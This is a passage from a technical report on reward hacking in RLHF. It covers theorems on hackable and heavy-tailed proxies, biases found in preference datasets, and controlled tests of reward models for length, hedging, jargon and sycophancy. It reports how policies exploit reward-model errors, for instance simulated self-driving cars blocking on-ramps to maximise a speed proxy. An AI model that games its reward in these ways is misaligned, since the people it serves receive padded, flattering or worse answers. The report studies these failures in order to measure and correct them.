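The weight does change how soon the true reward starts to fall. A reward model that used only the noisy reading would have the score 0.5 · s. Length would still rise, by 0.25 per unit of t, because better responses tend to be longer. But it would rise by only 0.50 for each unit of quality, compared with 0.88 before. The true reward would then gain 3.3 before falling, about three times as much, and would not peak until 44 nats. So responses can get longer during training even if the reward model does not reward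 length. To tell whether it does, one has to check whether they lengthen by more than the improvement in quality would explain.

### Proxies that could never mislead

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy but lowers the true reward. They prove that if every stochastic policy is allowed, the only proxies that are not hackable are constant ones and those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. The result still holds when the comparison is limited to policies with nearly optimal scores.

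The condition is so strict because a policy's value is an average over its responses. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and a proxy ranks them correctly but scores them 0, 1.5 and 2. A policy that gives the best response 60% of the time and the worst 40% has a true reward and a proxy reward of 1.2. A policy that always gives the middle response has a true reward of 1.0 and a proxy reward of 1.5. Moving from the first policy to the second raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward.

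The problem is easier when the set of policies is finite. In one of the paper's examples, a robot can clean any combination of three equally important rooms. A reward for cleaning two of the rooms is safe, because no choice it ranks higher is worse under the true reward. Rewarding only one room is unsafe, because cleaning that room then ranks above cleaning the other two.

Language models are stochastic, and training can change their probabilities by small amounts in almost any direction, so the strict version of the theorem applies. A learned reward model is therefore almost certainly hackable. But the definition covers every pair of policies, including pairs where optimisation would never lead from one to the other. If a proxy ranks all the responses to a prompt correctly, its covariance with the true reward cannot be negative under any policy. By the covariance identity, the KL-regularised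 optimum for the three responses never loses true reward as t increases, even though the proxy is hackable. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and note that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers all policy changes, so any guarantee must depend on limiting how the policy changes.

### Low average error is not enough

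A reward model with a very small average error can still be unsafe to optimise. Suppose that one response in a million is gibberish with a true reward of −10 and a score of 20, and that all the others have a true reward and a score of 0. The average absolute error is 30 divided by a million, or 0.00003, and a test on 10,000 random responses has only a 1% chance of including the gibberish. The tilt multiplies the gibberish's weight by exp(20t), so the optimal policy produces it 2% of the time at t = 0.5 and 99.8% of the time at t = 1.

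Theorists measure such failures by regret, which is how far a policy's true reward falls below the best available. Low average error on the reference policy's responses does not guarantee low regret, because optimisation can concentrate on the responses that contribute least to that average. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the gap between optimising the proxy and optimising the true reward grows exponentially with the size of the error and with t. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore evaluates a reward model by the true reward of the tilted policy it leads to, as well as by its prediction error.

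Best-of-n sampling offers some protection, because it can make a response at most n times as likely as before. The gibberish would appear about once in 10,000 prompts if n were 100, and in 63% of them if n were a million. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that best-of-n sampling suffers from reward hacking when n is large, although a well-chosen n can be optimal if the reference policy is likely enough to produce good responses. The worst-case regret grows roughly as the reward model's typical error times the square root of n, according to *Privacy Without Regret* (2026). The reward model scores the chosen response above a fresh one from the reference policy with probability n/(n + 1), so the measured win rate approaches 100% as n grows, whether or not the responses are improving.

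These warnings assume that a reward model can make large errors on rare responses. This is plausible for language models because there are far more possible texts than any test could cover. But the theorems describe worst cases and do not establish how often a reward model makes such errors on responses that a policy could learn to produce.

### Heavy-tailed errors

In the gibberish example, the policy has to move nearly 14 nats before the bad response dominates, so a strict limit on KL divergence would prevent the failure. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) identifies a case where even a strict limit would not work. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which states that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper treats the proxy as the true reward plus an error and examines how quickly large values become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed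 if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Power laws are an example.

If the proxy is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from it. Suppose the probability of a score above x is 1/x³. Scores above 1,000 then have a probability of one in a billion. A policy that produces them one time in 1,000 raises the average score by about 1.5, with a KL divergence of only 0.013 nats. If it instead produces scores above a million one time in a million, the gain is the same but the divergence is about 0.00003 nats. With a normal distribution of variance 1, a gain of 1.5 requires a divergence of at least 1.1 nats. When the true reward is light-tailed, a policy so close to the reference policy can have hardly any more true reward, so nearly all of the apparent improvement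 is error.

If the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) likewise finds that Goodhart's law has only a very weak effect when errors are normally distributed, but that power-law errors can make a measure negatively correlated with the goal.

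Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to see which case applies. The smaller model's scores looked approximately normal on 30,000 sequences of random tokens, as did the larger model's on 16,000 sequences written by a chatbot. The larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. A search for sequences with exceptionally high scores found none that a policy could exploit at a small KL divergence. Using the best one 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 nats and raise the average score by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, so it cannot rule out rarer and larger errors. Scores over texts of limited length always have a maximum, so strictly they cannot be heavy-tailed, but a reward model's scores could still behave as if they were up to a very high value.

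On this evidence, light tails are plausible for language models. It is less plausible that the error is independent of the true reward, because a reward model's error on a padded answer depends on its length, and length may also affect the true reward. In the two-feature example, all the features are normally distributed, but the true reward still falls after 4.15 nats because the responses whose length is most overrated also lose the most true reward from it. Kwa and colleagues give the same explanation for why experiments find overoptimisation even though reward models seem to be light-tailed.

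Selecting for a high score can fail to raise true reward even when the error averages zero at every level of true reward. If large errors occur only on mediocre responses, selecting for a high score will select mediocre responses. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), which drops the independence assumption, gives an example in which true reward falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. For spurious features, the error's relationship to true reward therefore matters more than how often extreme errors occur.

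### What a correlation can guarantee

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, make a weaker and more realistic assumption. They assume only that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation, ρ, over the reference policy's behaviour, which excludes absurd proxies such as the true reward with its sign reversed. By their definition, reward hacking occurs when optimising a correlated proxy leaves the policy with less true reward than the reference policy. In their traffic simulation, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journeys under normal driving. When they optimised it, self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps to keep highway traffic moving freely, and the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

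Laidlaw and colleagues' definition is narrower than this report's usual sense of reward hacking. In the two-feature example, the true reward starts to fall at t = 3.8, but their definition counts this as hacking only after t = 7.6, when the true reward drops below its initial value.

Their theorem is a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. With each gain measured in standard deviations under the reference policy,

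true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)].

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the average of π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1 over the optimised policy's responses. It penalises large changes far more than KL divergence does. A response that has become 1,000 times as likely contributes 999 to this average but only log 1,000, or 6.9, to the KL divergence. The bound holds because the part of the proxy unrelated to the true reward has variance 1 − ρ², and a policy cannot shift the average of that part by much without a large χ².

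In the two-feature example with q as the true reward, ρ is 0.76. At 0.1 nats the actual gain is 0.34 standard deviations, and the bound guarantees 0.18. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a revised bound from the worst true reward consistent with the correlation, and it guarantees 0.24. But both bounds fall to zero at 0.75 nats, about as far as best-of-n sampling moves with n at 4 or 5. Beyond that they guarantee no gain, although the true reward keeps rising forever. With q − 0.3l² as the true reward, they reach zero at 0.60 nats, long before the true reward peaks at 4.15. A correlation on the reference policy's responses is compatible with both true rewards and with many worse ones, so a guarantee that uses only the correlation has to hold for all of them.

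The guarantee also doesn't cover behaviour that the reference policy never produces. Liu and colleagues point out that the correlation places no constraint on such behaviour, so its true reward could be arbitrarily bad. A language model gives nearly every text some tiny probability, so the theorem formally applies, but χ² becomes enormous when a policy favours texts that were almost impossible under the reference policy.

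A positive correlation is probably the easiest assumption in these general results to defend for a language model, because developers train the reward model on similar responses. Researchers have to measure it within each prompt, though, because each prompt's scores include an arbitrary constant that would distort a correlation calculated across prompts.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the chi-squared penalty in RLHF, using a larger reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. The reference policy scored 16.37. Training without a penalty reduced the score to 9.16, while the best setting of the usual KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty raised it to 16.94. The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the standard deviation between training runs, which was 0.27 for the KL penalty. Using either penalty mattered much more than the choice between them. Choosing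 the best setting required access to the stand-in for the true reward, which developers who train on human preferences do not have.

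## Observation: what preference datasets contain and what reward models take from them

The theory above relied on invented features with assumed correlations. To find real features and correlations, researchers can compare the chosen and rejected responses in developers' existing preference data. They can also train reward models on that data and see which pairs the models rank correctly. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects earlier findings of this kind, for example that raters more often choose longer responses and responses that match the user's beliefs. Most of this work tested features that researchers already suspected, so it could not reveal unexpected ones.

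### Finding features without choosing them in advance

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) extracts the features from the data. Its method starts with an embedding model, which converts a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Subtracting response B's list from response A's gives 1,536 numbers that describe how the two responses differ, but people can't interpret these numbers directly.

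A sparse autoencoder makes the difference readable. This small neural network converts the 1,536 numbers into 32 feature values, sets all but about four of them to zero, and approximately reconstructs the original numbers from the rest. Training minimises the reconstruction error. Because so few values remain, the error is lowest when each feature captures a difference that recurs in many pairs, such as one response using emojis and the other not. The sign of the value shows which response has more of the feature.

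A language model then reads five pairs with large values of a feature and writes a short description of it. A second language model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep it only if the resulting labels correlate with the feature's values. On average, about 20 of the 32 descriptions passed, compared with about five when the researchers replaced the autoencoder with principal components, a standard way to summarise data.

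None of these steps uses the raters' choices, so they show only what a dataset could measure, which depends on how its developers generated the responses. PRISM and Community Alignment, two datasets of chatbot conversations, gave participants the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. Community Alignment asked one language model for four responses with diverse values, and these differ more in content, such as whether they discuss the environment. If both responses in every pair took the same position, the raters' choices could not show which position they preferred.

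The last step relates each feature to the choices with a logistic regression,

P(a rater prefers A to B) = σ(α + β · z + γ · ℓ),

where z is the feature's value and ℓ is the difference in word count. The researchers convert β into a change in win rate, which is how much more often A would win if A had the feature than if B had it, with the difference in length held fixed.

### How much a few features explain

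Movva and colleagues tested how much the features capture by using them to predict choices, then compared the result with a 3-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. They measured accuracy by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. Averaged over five datasets, the features scored 0.672 and the reward model 0.766. The features achieved about 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing, and 84% of the improvement from the full embeddings.

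The share ranged from 93% on LMArena, a website where users vote between chatbots' answers, to 30% on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers had also removed questions with objectively correct answers, where correctness might matter more than anything an embedding captures. The features predict many of the same choices as the reward model, but the reward model might not be using them.

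The features come from the responses alone. In a separate test with full embeddings, adding information about how each response relates to its prompt raised the average AUC only from 0.717 to 0.726. So a reward model could predict many choices while largely ignoring the prompt, as the earlier theory suggested. This does not show that raters ignored the prompt, because a response often reveals what the user asked, for instance by opening with "For a trip to Rome under $1000".

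### What raters favoured, and where datasets conflict

The table gives the features with the largest positive and largest negative change in win rate, in percentage points, for each of the seven datasets Movva and colleagues analysed. Where two features tied, it gives one of them.

| Dataset | Largest increase | Largest decrease |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text (+19) | Refusing the request (−31) |
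| Community Alignment | Direct, practical suggestions (+36) | Narrative prose instead of lists (−48) |
| HH-RLHF | Neutral tone without profanity (+14) | Uncertainty or deflection instead of a direct answer (−14) |
| PRISM | An informative answer instead of a refusal or brief acknowledgment (+44) | Answering only "yes" (−32) |
| Reddit | Concise, direct advice (+31) | A brief reply without substance (−12) |
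| PKU-SafeRLHF | A reflective, essay-style answer (+10) | Fulfilling a harmful request (−34) |
| Tulu 3 | Coherent, fluent language (+43) | A short, minimal response (−34) |

Raters generally liked direct answers and structured formatting, but many other preferences reversed from one dataset to another. Flippant jokes made responses more popular on Reddit and LMArena but less popular in HH-RLHF. Reddit users favoured responses that criticised and warned of harm, while Community Alignment's participants disliked them. The sharpest conflict was over safety. LMArena's users voted against refusals, while PKU-SafeRLHF's raters voted against compliance with harmful requests. Developers often mix several datasets to train one reward model, which cannot represent these disagreements with a single score per response.

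Movva and colleagues read the LMArena pairs with the strongest values of the refusal feature and found correct refusals of toxic requests, paired with responses that often contained the unsafe material. A user who asks for such material and then votes for it may well have a genuine preference for it, even if developers do not want to satisfy that preference. The LMArena result is therefore not a spurious correlation in the usual sense.

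The researchers reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs with the strongest values and trained a new reward model to see what it would learn from these votes. They tested it on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models. Accuracy on the safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and accuracy elsewhere did not change significantly. Since the training texts stayed the same, the reversed labels must have caused the improvement. A small, identifiable part of the data can therefore determine how a reward model scores responses to a whole class of requests.

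In the Community Alignment dataset, responses that emphasised sustainability won 34 percentage points less often, although 75% of the participants placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. When one user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, the chosen response suggested a black tuxedo, and the rejected one advised renting or buying second-hand to protect the environment. Movva and colleagues conclude that raters disliked sustainability where it was irrelevant. Political attitudes may also explain part of the effect, because its size varied with raters' politics. A reward model that learned to penalise any mention of sustainability would also give lower scores to good answers for users who had asked about it.

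### Counterfactual memorisation

These results describe the data, and a reward model may learn only some of what is there. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, examined the models directly by comparing their performance on the same pair with and without that pair in the training set. They define

counterfactual memorisation = (average probability given to the rater's choice when the pair is in training) − (the same average when the pair is held out).

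Suppose a user chose a one-sentence answer over a four-paragraph one. If models trained on that pair give the short answer an average 85% chance of winning, and models that never saw it give 30%, memorisation is the difference, 0.55. The models had to learn this choice from the pair itself, because what they learned from other pairs led them to favour the longer answer. A pair with averages of 95% and 90% has a memorisation of only 0.05. A pair with 25% and 20% has the same memorisation, although both groups of models get it wrong, so the paper also analyses the two averages separately.

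The experiment used about 58,000 pairs from PRISM and 137,000 from the English part of Community Alignment. For each dataset, Verhoeven and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter reward model on each of 25 overlapping subsets, with every pair included in 20 subsets and left out of five. They included or left out all of a person's comparisons together, so that a model could not learn someone's tastes from one pair and apply them to a pair outside its training data. They deliberately trained for three passes through the data, although a single pass gave the best accuracy. A smaller experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model led to the same conclusions.

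They then described each response with 84 features, including length, emotion, politeness, refusals and sycophancy, and added the datasets' information about users and language models. They used a small neural network to predict the reward models' performance on each pair from these descriptions. Its R², the share of the variation it explained, was as follows.

| Dataset | Performance on pairs in training | Performance on held-out pairs | Counterfactual memorisation |
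|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| Community Alignment | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.33 |

A short list of features thus accounts for much of the reward models' behaviour. The lower values for memorisation may partly reflect noise, because each held-out average comes from only five models. Verhoeven and colleagues also stress that these are associations, and that establishing what causes a model's scores would require intervening on its internal representations.

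### What the reward models memorised

PRISM's participants scored every response from 1 to 100, so the margin between two scores measures how strongly they preferred one response to the other. Reward models did better on training pairs with larger margins, but on held-out pairs the margin made little difference except at the extremes. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation, because an ideal reward model would learn general rules for the obvious cases and memorise the difficult ones.

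The training method may have produced part of this result on PRISM, because the loss included a term for the rater's margin. In Llama 2's reward modelling, such a term helped on clear-cut pairs and hurt on similar ones. The same pattern appeared on Community Alignment without that term, though there the researchers had to estimate margins from how often different users agreed about the same responses. It is also unclear whether memorising close calls would be better, since the label may be nearly random when the rater was almost indifferent.

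**How developers built the dataset.** On PRISM, the strongest predictor of all three quantities was which language model had written each response. The reward models did not receive the language model's name but could detect its style. Their average scores ranked the 21 language models much as users did, and they performed poorly on held-out pairs where users rejected a response from a usually popular model. The reward models may be using stylistic mannerisms as a shortcut, or they may be scoring quality correctly, because better language models write better answers and a model's identity is a proxy for any quality that the 84 features fail to measure.

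All of Community Alignment's responses come from one language model, so this explanation cannot apply there. The reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from users with at most a secondary education. These users did not differ from the others in English proficiency or choice of topics, but nearly all had joined in a second wave of recruitment that sought less educated participants. They may have wanted different things, or the second wave may have judged differently for some other reason. Education and recruitment wave overlap too closely to separate their effects.

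**Length and compliance.** The reward models gave higher scores to longer, more complex responses and to responses that complied with the request. These features affected scores more on held-out pairs than on training pairs. On PRISM, the average effect of length and complexity was more than twice as large on held-out pairs as on training pairs. The reward models apparently applied a general rule that longer is better and memorised the exceptions. They also had to memorise cases where users preferred a refusal. During optimisation, a policy produces new responses that no memorised exception covers, so the general rule would apply.

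Sycophancy did not fit this pattern. Its three measures together had little effect, and the reward models did worse on held-out pairs in which only the chosen response accepted the user's framing without question. The models therefore favored such responses less than the users did, so training on sycophantic choices does not necessarily make a reward model exaggerate the preference for sycophancy.

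Verhoeven and colleagues also applied Movva's method to these pairs, using embeddings from the 1-billion-parameter model. They had difficulty reproducing the published features, and many of the features they found were near duplicates. Movva and colleagues had obtained similar features with two embedding models and with two random seeds, but only on HH-RLHF. The feature descriptions are therefore better treated as suggestions to check than as a definitive list of what a dataset contains.

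### Cause, companion or sample

A feature may predict people's choices because it caused them, because it tends to occur with something else that did, or because of who judged which responses. LMArena voters' preference for headings and lists could have any of these explanations. Users may find formatted answers easier to read, stronger chatbots may use more formatting as well as write better content, or people whose questions suit a list may be over-represented among the voters. Movva and colleagues adjust for length but not for which chatbot wrote the answer, and they caution that their features may not cause people's choices.

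Comparing datasets can rule out some explanations. In Community Alignment, formatting cannot be a proxy for who wrote the response, yet raters still chose lists over prose by a wide margin. Some said they chose based on formatting, including one who picked a bike tour because the list made the route easier to understand. This suggests a genuine preference for lists, though the researchers estimate that 18% of raters preferred paragraphs. Content could still explain part of the gap if the prose responses were also more philosophical.

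The third possibility is confounding, which arises from the hidden traits that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar warn about. The data contain only the choices people made about the pairs they saw, not the choices they would have made about other pairs.

Their example of medical experts who like jargon shows how large the distortion can be if we add hypothetical numbers. Suppose experts and lay users each judge 100 pairs. Because experts ask technical questions, 80 of their pairs have jargon in only one response, compared with 20 of the lay users' pairs. Experts choose the jargon 80% of the time and lay users 30%, so jargon wins 64 + 6 = 70 of these 100 comparisons. If each group had judged 50 of them, jargon would have won 55, and lay users would still have rejected it most of the time.

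Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend adjusting for traits such as expertise, which requires developers to record those traits and have enough comparisons from each group. Assigning prompts at random would also remove the link between people's tastes and the pairs they see. Users wrote their own prompts in PRISM, and researchers supplied only about 2% of the prompts in Community Alignment, so both datasets are open to this kind of confounding.

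### Why held-out accuracy can mislead

Shortcuts that held-out comparisons share with the training set can inflate a reward model's accuracy, and recognising the writer may be one of them.

Suppose that 80% of the held-out pairs contain responses from two different language models, and that users choose the more popular model's response in 70% of those pairs. A reward model that judged responses only by which language model wrote them would be right in 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50% = 66% of all pairs. Verhoeven's reward models were right in 63% of held-out pairs from PRISM and 69% from Community Alignment. Accuracy at that level is consistent with reward models that only recognise the writer, but it does not show that Verhoeven's models worked this way.

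In reinforcement learning, all the responses come from one policy, so recognising which model wrote a response would not help to judge it. The reward model would still give higher scores to responses with the mannerisms of the popular language models. By the covariance identity, training would amplify those mannerisms in the policy, whether or not they improved its answers.

Public benchmarks can also contain artefacts. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) points out that the original RewardBench marks the final answer with a LaTeX box in correct mathematics solutions and with the heading "# Answer" in incorrect ones. A reward model could therefore choose correctly by looking at the format. The best models score above 95% on this benchmark, but that figure alone does not show how much of their success comes from judging the mathematics.

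A reward model's score can also depend on which language model wrote the response, for reasons unrelated to the raters. *RewardBench 2* found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from the language model they were built on, even after accounting for the source of their training data. A benchmark that includes such text may therefore overstate the performance of some reward models and understate that of others.

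Collecting more comparisons of the same kind does not remove these artefacts. When *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) increased the number of comparisons from 200 to 2,000 in simulated robot tasks, standard reward models improved only slightly before plateauing. The paper attributes this to their continued reliance on spurious features.

Verhoeven and colleagues recommend testing on whole groups of users or whole language models held out of the training data. A reward model that has learned the style of particular writers would lose its advantage on this test. But if better answers tend to be longer whoever writes them, a reward model that credits length would still do well. Counterfactual pairs can expose this reliance on length.

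## Controlled tests: rewriting responses and probing the reward model

Counterfactual pairs, which are versions of the same response that differ only in length, can show whether a reward model rewards length itself. If the longer version scores higher, neither better content nor a better writer can explain the difference. Researchers need human raters only if they also want to know whether people would choose the same version.

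Keeping everything else fixed is difficult. A language model usually writes the second version, and even when it is told, for example, to make a film review negative and change nothing else, it tends to change other things too.

### Rewriting twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, propose a correction for these unwanted changes. They define the effect of a feature on a reward model as

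average effect = E[r(x, y with the feature) − r(x, y without it)],

where the two versions of the response y are otherwise identical. One could estimate this from an existing dataset by subtracting the average score of responses without the feature from the average score of those with it, but that comparison includes everything that accompanies the feature. Rewriting each response once, and comparing it with the original, removes this problem and creates another, because the language model tidies the text as it goes. GPT-4o, which Reber and colleagues used, nearly always corrected typos, whatever they had told it to change.

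They demonstrated the error by testing whether starting a film review with a vowel affects its score, which it should not. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. One of these scored −7.6, and rewriting it to start with a consonant raised the score to −5.6 because the rewrite also removed the typos. A single rewrite would therefore suggest a penalty of 2.0 for starting with a vowel. RATE adds a second rewrite that makes the review start with a vowel again. This version also has no typos and scores −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero. As the share of misspelt words rose, the simple comparison and the single rewrite both showed a growing penalty for vowels, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero.

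The method works if accidental changes are equally likely in both directions and alter the score by the same amount whether or not the feature is present. Corrected typos plausibly meet both conditions. Length is a harder case, because a language model must add content to lengthen a response and remove content to shorten it. Suppose the longer version gains an example that raises the score by 0.5, and the shorter version loses it. The effects of the corrected typos cancel out, but the 0.5 remains and counts as an effect of length. Reber and colleagues accept that the wording of the instruction partly defines the feature, and that judging the quality of a rewrite is subjective.

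On several leading reward models, the simple comparison gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that the length bias of reward models may be mainly an artefact of simple comparisons. One reward model designed to correct another's length bias had improved less than it seemed, and may have started to penalise complexity. Length may still affect scores, but a correlation between the two is poor evidence that it does.

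### Five features, judged by reward models and by people

Bharadwaj and colleagues used double rewriting to compare reward models with people on length, structure (mostly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 pairs for each feature. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, as LMArena was then called. The sycophancy questions contained an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. The vagueness questions were about research on language processing, where a general answer is clearly less useful than a specific one. Three people judged each pair. Crowd workers judged four of the features, and the researchers judged vagueness because it required expertise. The four reward models had 2 to 27 billion parameters, and their developers had trained them all on the same collection of comparisons.

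The paper uses two measures. Skew is the share of pairs in which the version with more of the feature is chosen. Miscalibration is the share in which the reward model's choice differs from the human majority's. A reward model can have the same skew as the raters and still be miscalibrated. If each chooses the flattering version half the time, for example, they could agree on every pair or on none.

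Averaged over the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the figure was above 50%. The models scored the version with more jargon higher in 47.5% of pairs, while people chose it in only 20.9%. The models therefore did not favour jargon overall, but they did not penalise it as people did. A model that favoured jargon at the same rate, but independently of people's choices, would disagree with them in about 49% of pairs, so the models' scores seem to have contained almost no information about people's choices on jargon. Disagreement was lower for length, although the models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs and people chose it in only 33.7%.

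Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated the difference in each feature with the choices made by a reward model and by people. The average correlation was +0.36 for the reward model and −0.12 for people, so features that people mildly disliked tended to raise the score.

Structure and sycophancy do not fit this pattern. The reward models chose the more structured version in 89.5% of pairs, but people chose it about as often, and the two disagreed on about 15% of pairs, the lowest rate for any feature. A reward model that favours lists this much is reproducing its raters' taste, whether or not that taste is a mistake. The reward models chose the more sycophantic version slightly less often than people, who chose it about half the time, though the two still disagreed on about 41% of pairs. The excess sycophancy in the paper comes from its other group of models, three general-purpose chatbots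 asked to say which response was better. They chose the sycophantic version in roughly 75–85% of pairs.

The human verdicts are also a weak standard for some features. The paper measures agreement among raters by counting a unanimous verdict as 1 and a two-to-one verdict as two thirds. Three raters choosing at random would average 75% on this measure, or slightly less if some declared a tie. The paper's raters averaged 72% on length, 74% on sycophancy, 77% on jargon, 81% on structure and 86% on vagueness. Much of the disagreement over length and sycophancy could therefore be noise in the majority vote. The skew figures are more reliable, because random voting would pull people's 33.7% towards 50%.

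Double rewriting also did not always isolate the feature. In the paper's example of vagueness, the vague response covers eight labelled topics, from "Data Utilization" to "Prospective Trajectories", while the specific one is in prose. Because the reward models strongly favored structure, this difference in format may explain some of their apparent preference for vagueness. The appendix also gives the same instruction for undoing the structure and sycophancy rewrites. This is probably a copying error, but if the researchers did use that instruction, the structure pairs would not test what they are meant to.

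### Retraining on counterfactual pairs

To find out where the reward models got these tendencies, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the models' training data. When only one response was structured, it had won 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it had won 54.4%. They conclude that reward models turn small imbalances in the data into strong tendencies. In the controlled comparisons, however, the response with jargon won only a fifth of the time. Perhaps jargon usually accompanies expertise, and raters of the ordinary pairs were choosing the expertise. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest instead that people noticed the features more when nothing else differed.

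To correct the models, they took training pairs in which neither response had the feature and rewrote the losing response to include it, keeping the same winner. They then trained each reward model further on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature. For structure and jargon, they also added some ordinary comparisons. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Feature | Change in how often the model chose it | Change in disagreement with people | 95% interval for the change in disagreement |
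|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench hardly changed. But the improvement is clear only for vagueness and jargon. For structure and sycophancy, disagreement rose, though by less than the margin of error. The models had not scored these features more highly than people did, so training them to score the features lower could only move their scores further from human preferences.

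This happens because the new pairs always put the feature in the losing response, which trains the reward model to penalize it, whereas the ties used by Moya and colleagues train the model to ignore it. A penalty is appropriate for jargon, which the raters disliked, but not for lists, which they liked. The result also doesn't establish where the tendencies came from, since training on the new pairs would lower the score for jargon whether the original preference came from an imbalance in the data, the base model or something else.

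### Tests with a known right answer

Noisy verdicts matter less when one of the two responses is wrong. Fein and colleagues built most of their tests from questions with known answers, in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. They examined four recent reward models, including the one then ranked first on RewardBench 2. They also examined an older one based on DeBERTa, a smaller language model.

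The table shows the share of pairs in the padding test in which each model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one. The last column, explained below, shows the result after an internal signal for length was removed.

| Reward model | Correct solution of normal length | Padded correct solution | Padded, with the length signal removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
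| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones when their lengths were similar, so its 83.7% probably reflects mostly a preference for longer text. Among the newer models, AllenAI's dropped the most with padding, falling 25 points to near chance. Penalizing padding somewhat is reasonable, since Bharadwaj's raters also disliked it, but it becomes an error when the penalty outweighs correctness.

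A second test compared answers beginning "The answer is" with answers beginning "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". Fein and colleagues argue that a competent reward model should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a direct wrong answer last. All five models tended to score direct answers above hedged ones, even when the answer was wrong. On mathematics questions, the Skywork-Llama model scored the hedged version of a wrong answer above the direct version only 0.7% of the time. Hedging the correct answer also lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6 points on average, because they often scored a hedged correct answer below a direct wrong one. Training on such scores would reward a policy for dropping its hedges, whether or not its answers were correct.

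The models were also sensitive to the order of a question's options. DeBERTa favoured the last option, while the newer models tended to favour the first over the last. The size of the effect varied by subject. When the options appeared in a sentence, the Skywork-Llama model's accuracy on mathematics differed by 24.3 points between the first and last positions, but the difference was zero on a collection of mixed reasoning tasks.

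To test sycophancy, Fein and colleagues kept only the questions that a reward model got right on its own, then had the user suggest a wrong answer. Agreement with the user ranged from 24% for Skywork-Qwen-8B to 63% for DeBERTa, with the AllenAI model at 58%. These results are compatible with Bharadwaj's finding that reward models favored sycophancy no more than people did, because his pairs varied how agreeable an answer sounded on a matter of opinion, while these questions had correct answers that the reward model could otherwise identify. Fein and colleagues did not ask people to judge the same pairs, so their test measures factual errors but not departures from human preferences.

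Their last test examined whether reward models favor the writing styles of particular language models. For each of 4,800 responses, they calculated how much more probable it was under one language model than under nine others, then correlated this with the reward. The average correlation was weak, at about 0.1 in absolute value, but all five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.37. This test is the least controlled because it involves no rewriting, so responses in that style may also have been better, and because it pools scores from different prompts, which are not strictly comparable.

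### Removing one direction

Fein and colleagues then tried to repair these faults without retraining. In the standard design, a reward model's last layer turns a response into a long list of numbers, h, and the score is a weighted sum, w · h. To find a direction for length, they averaged h over padded solutions, subtracted the average over concise ones, and scaled the result to length 1. Calling this direction p, they replaced h with

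h′ = h − α(p · h)p,

which removes the part of h that lies along p when α is 1. The score becomes w · h − α(p · h)(w · p). If w · p is zero, the reward model gives the direction no weight and the score stays as it was.

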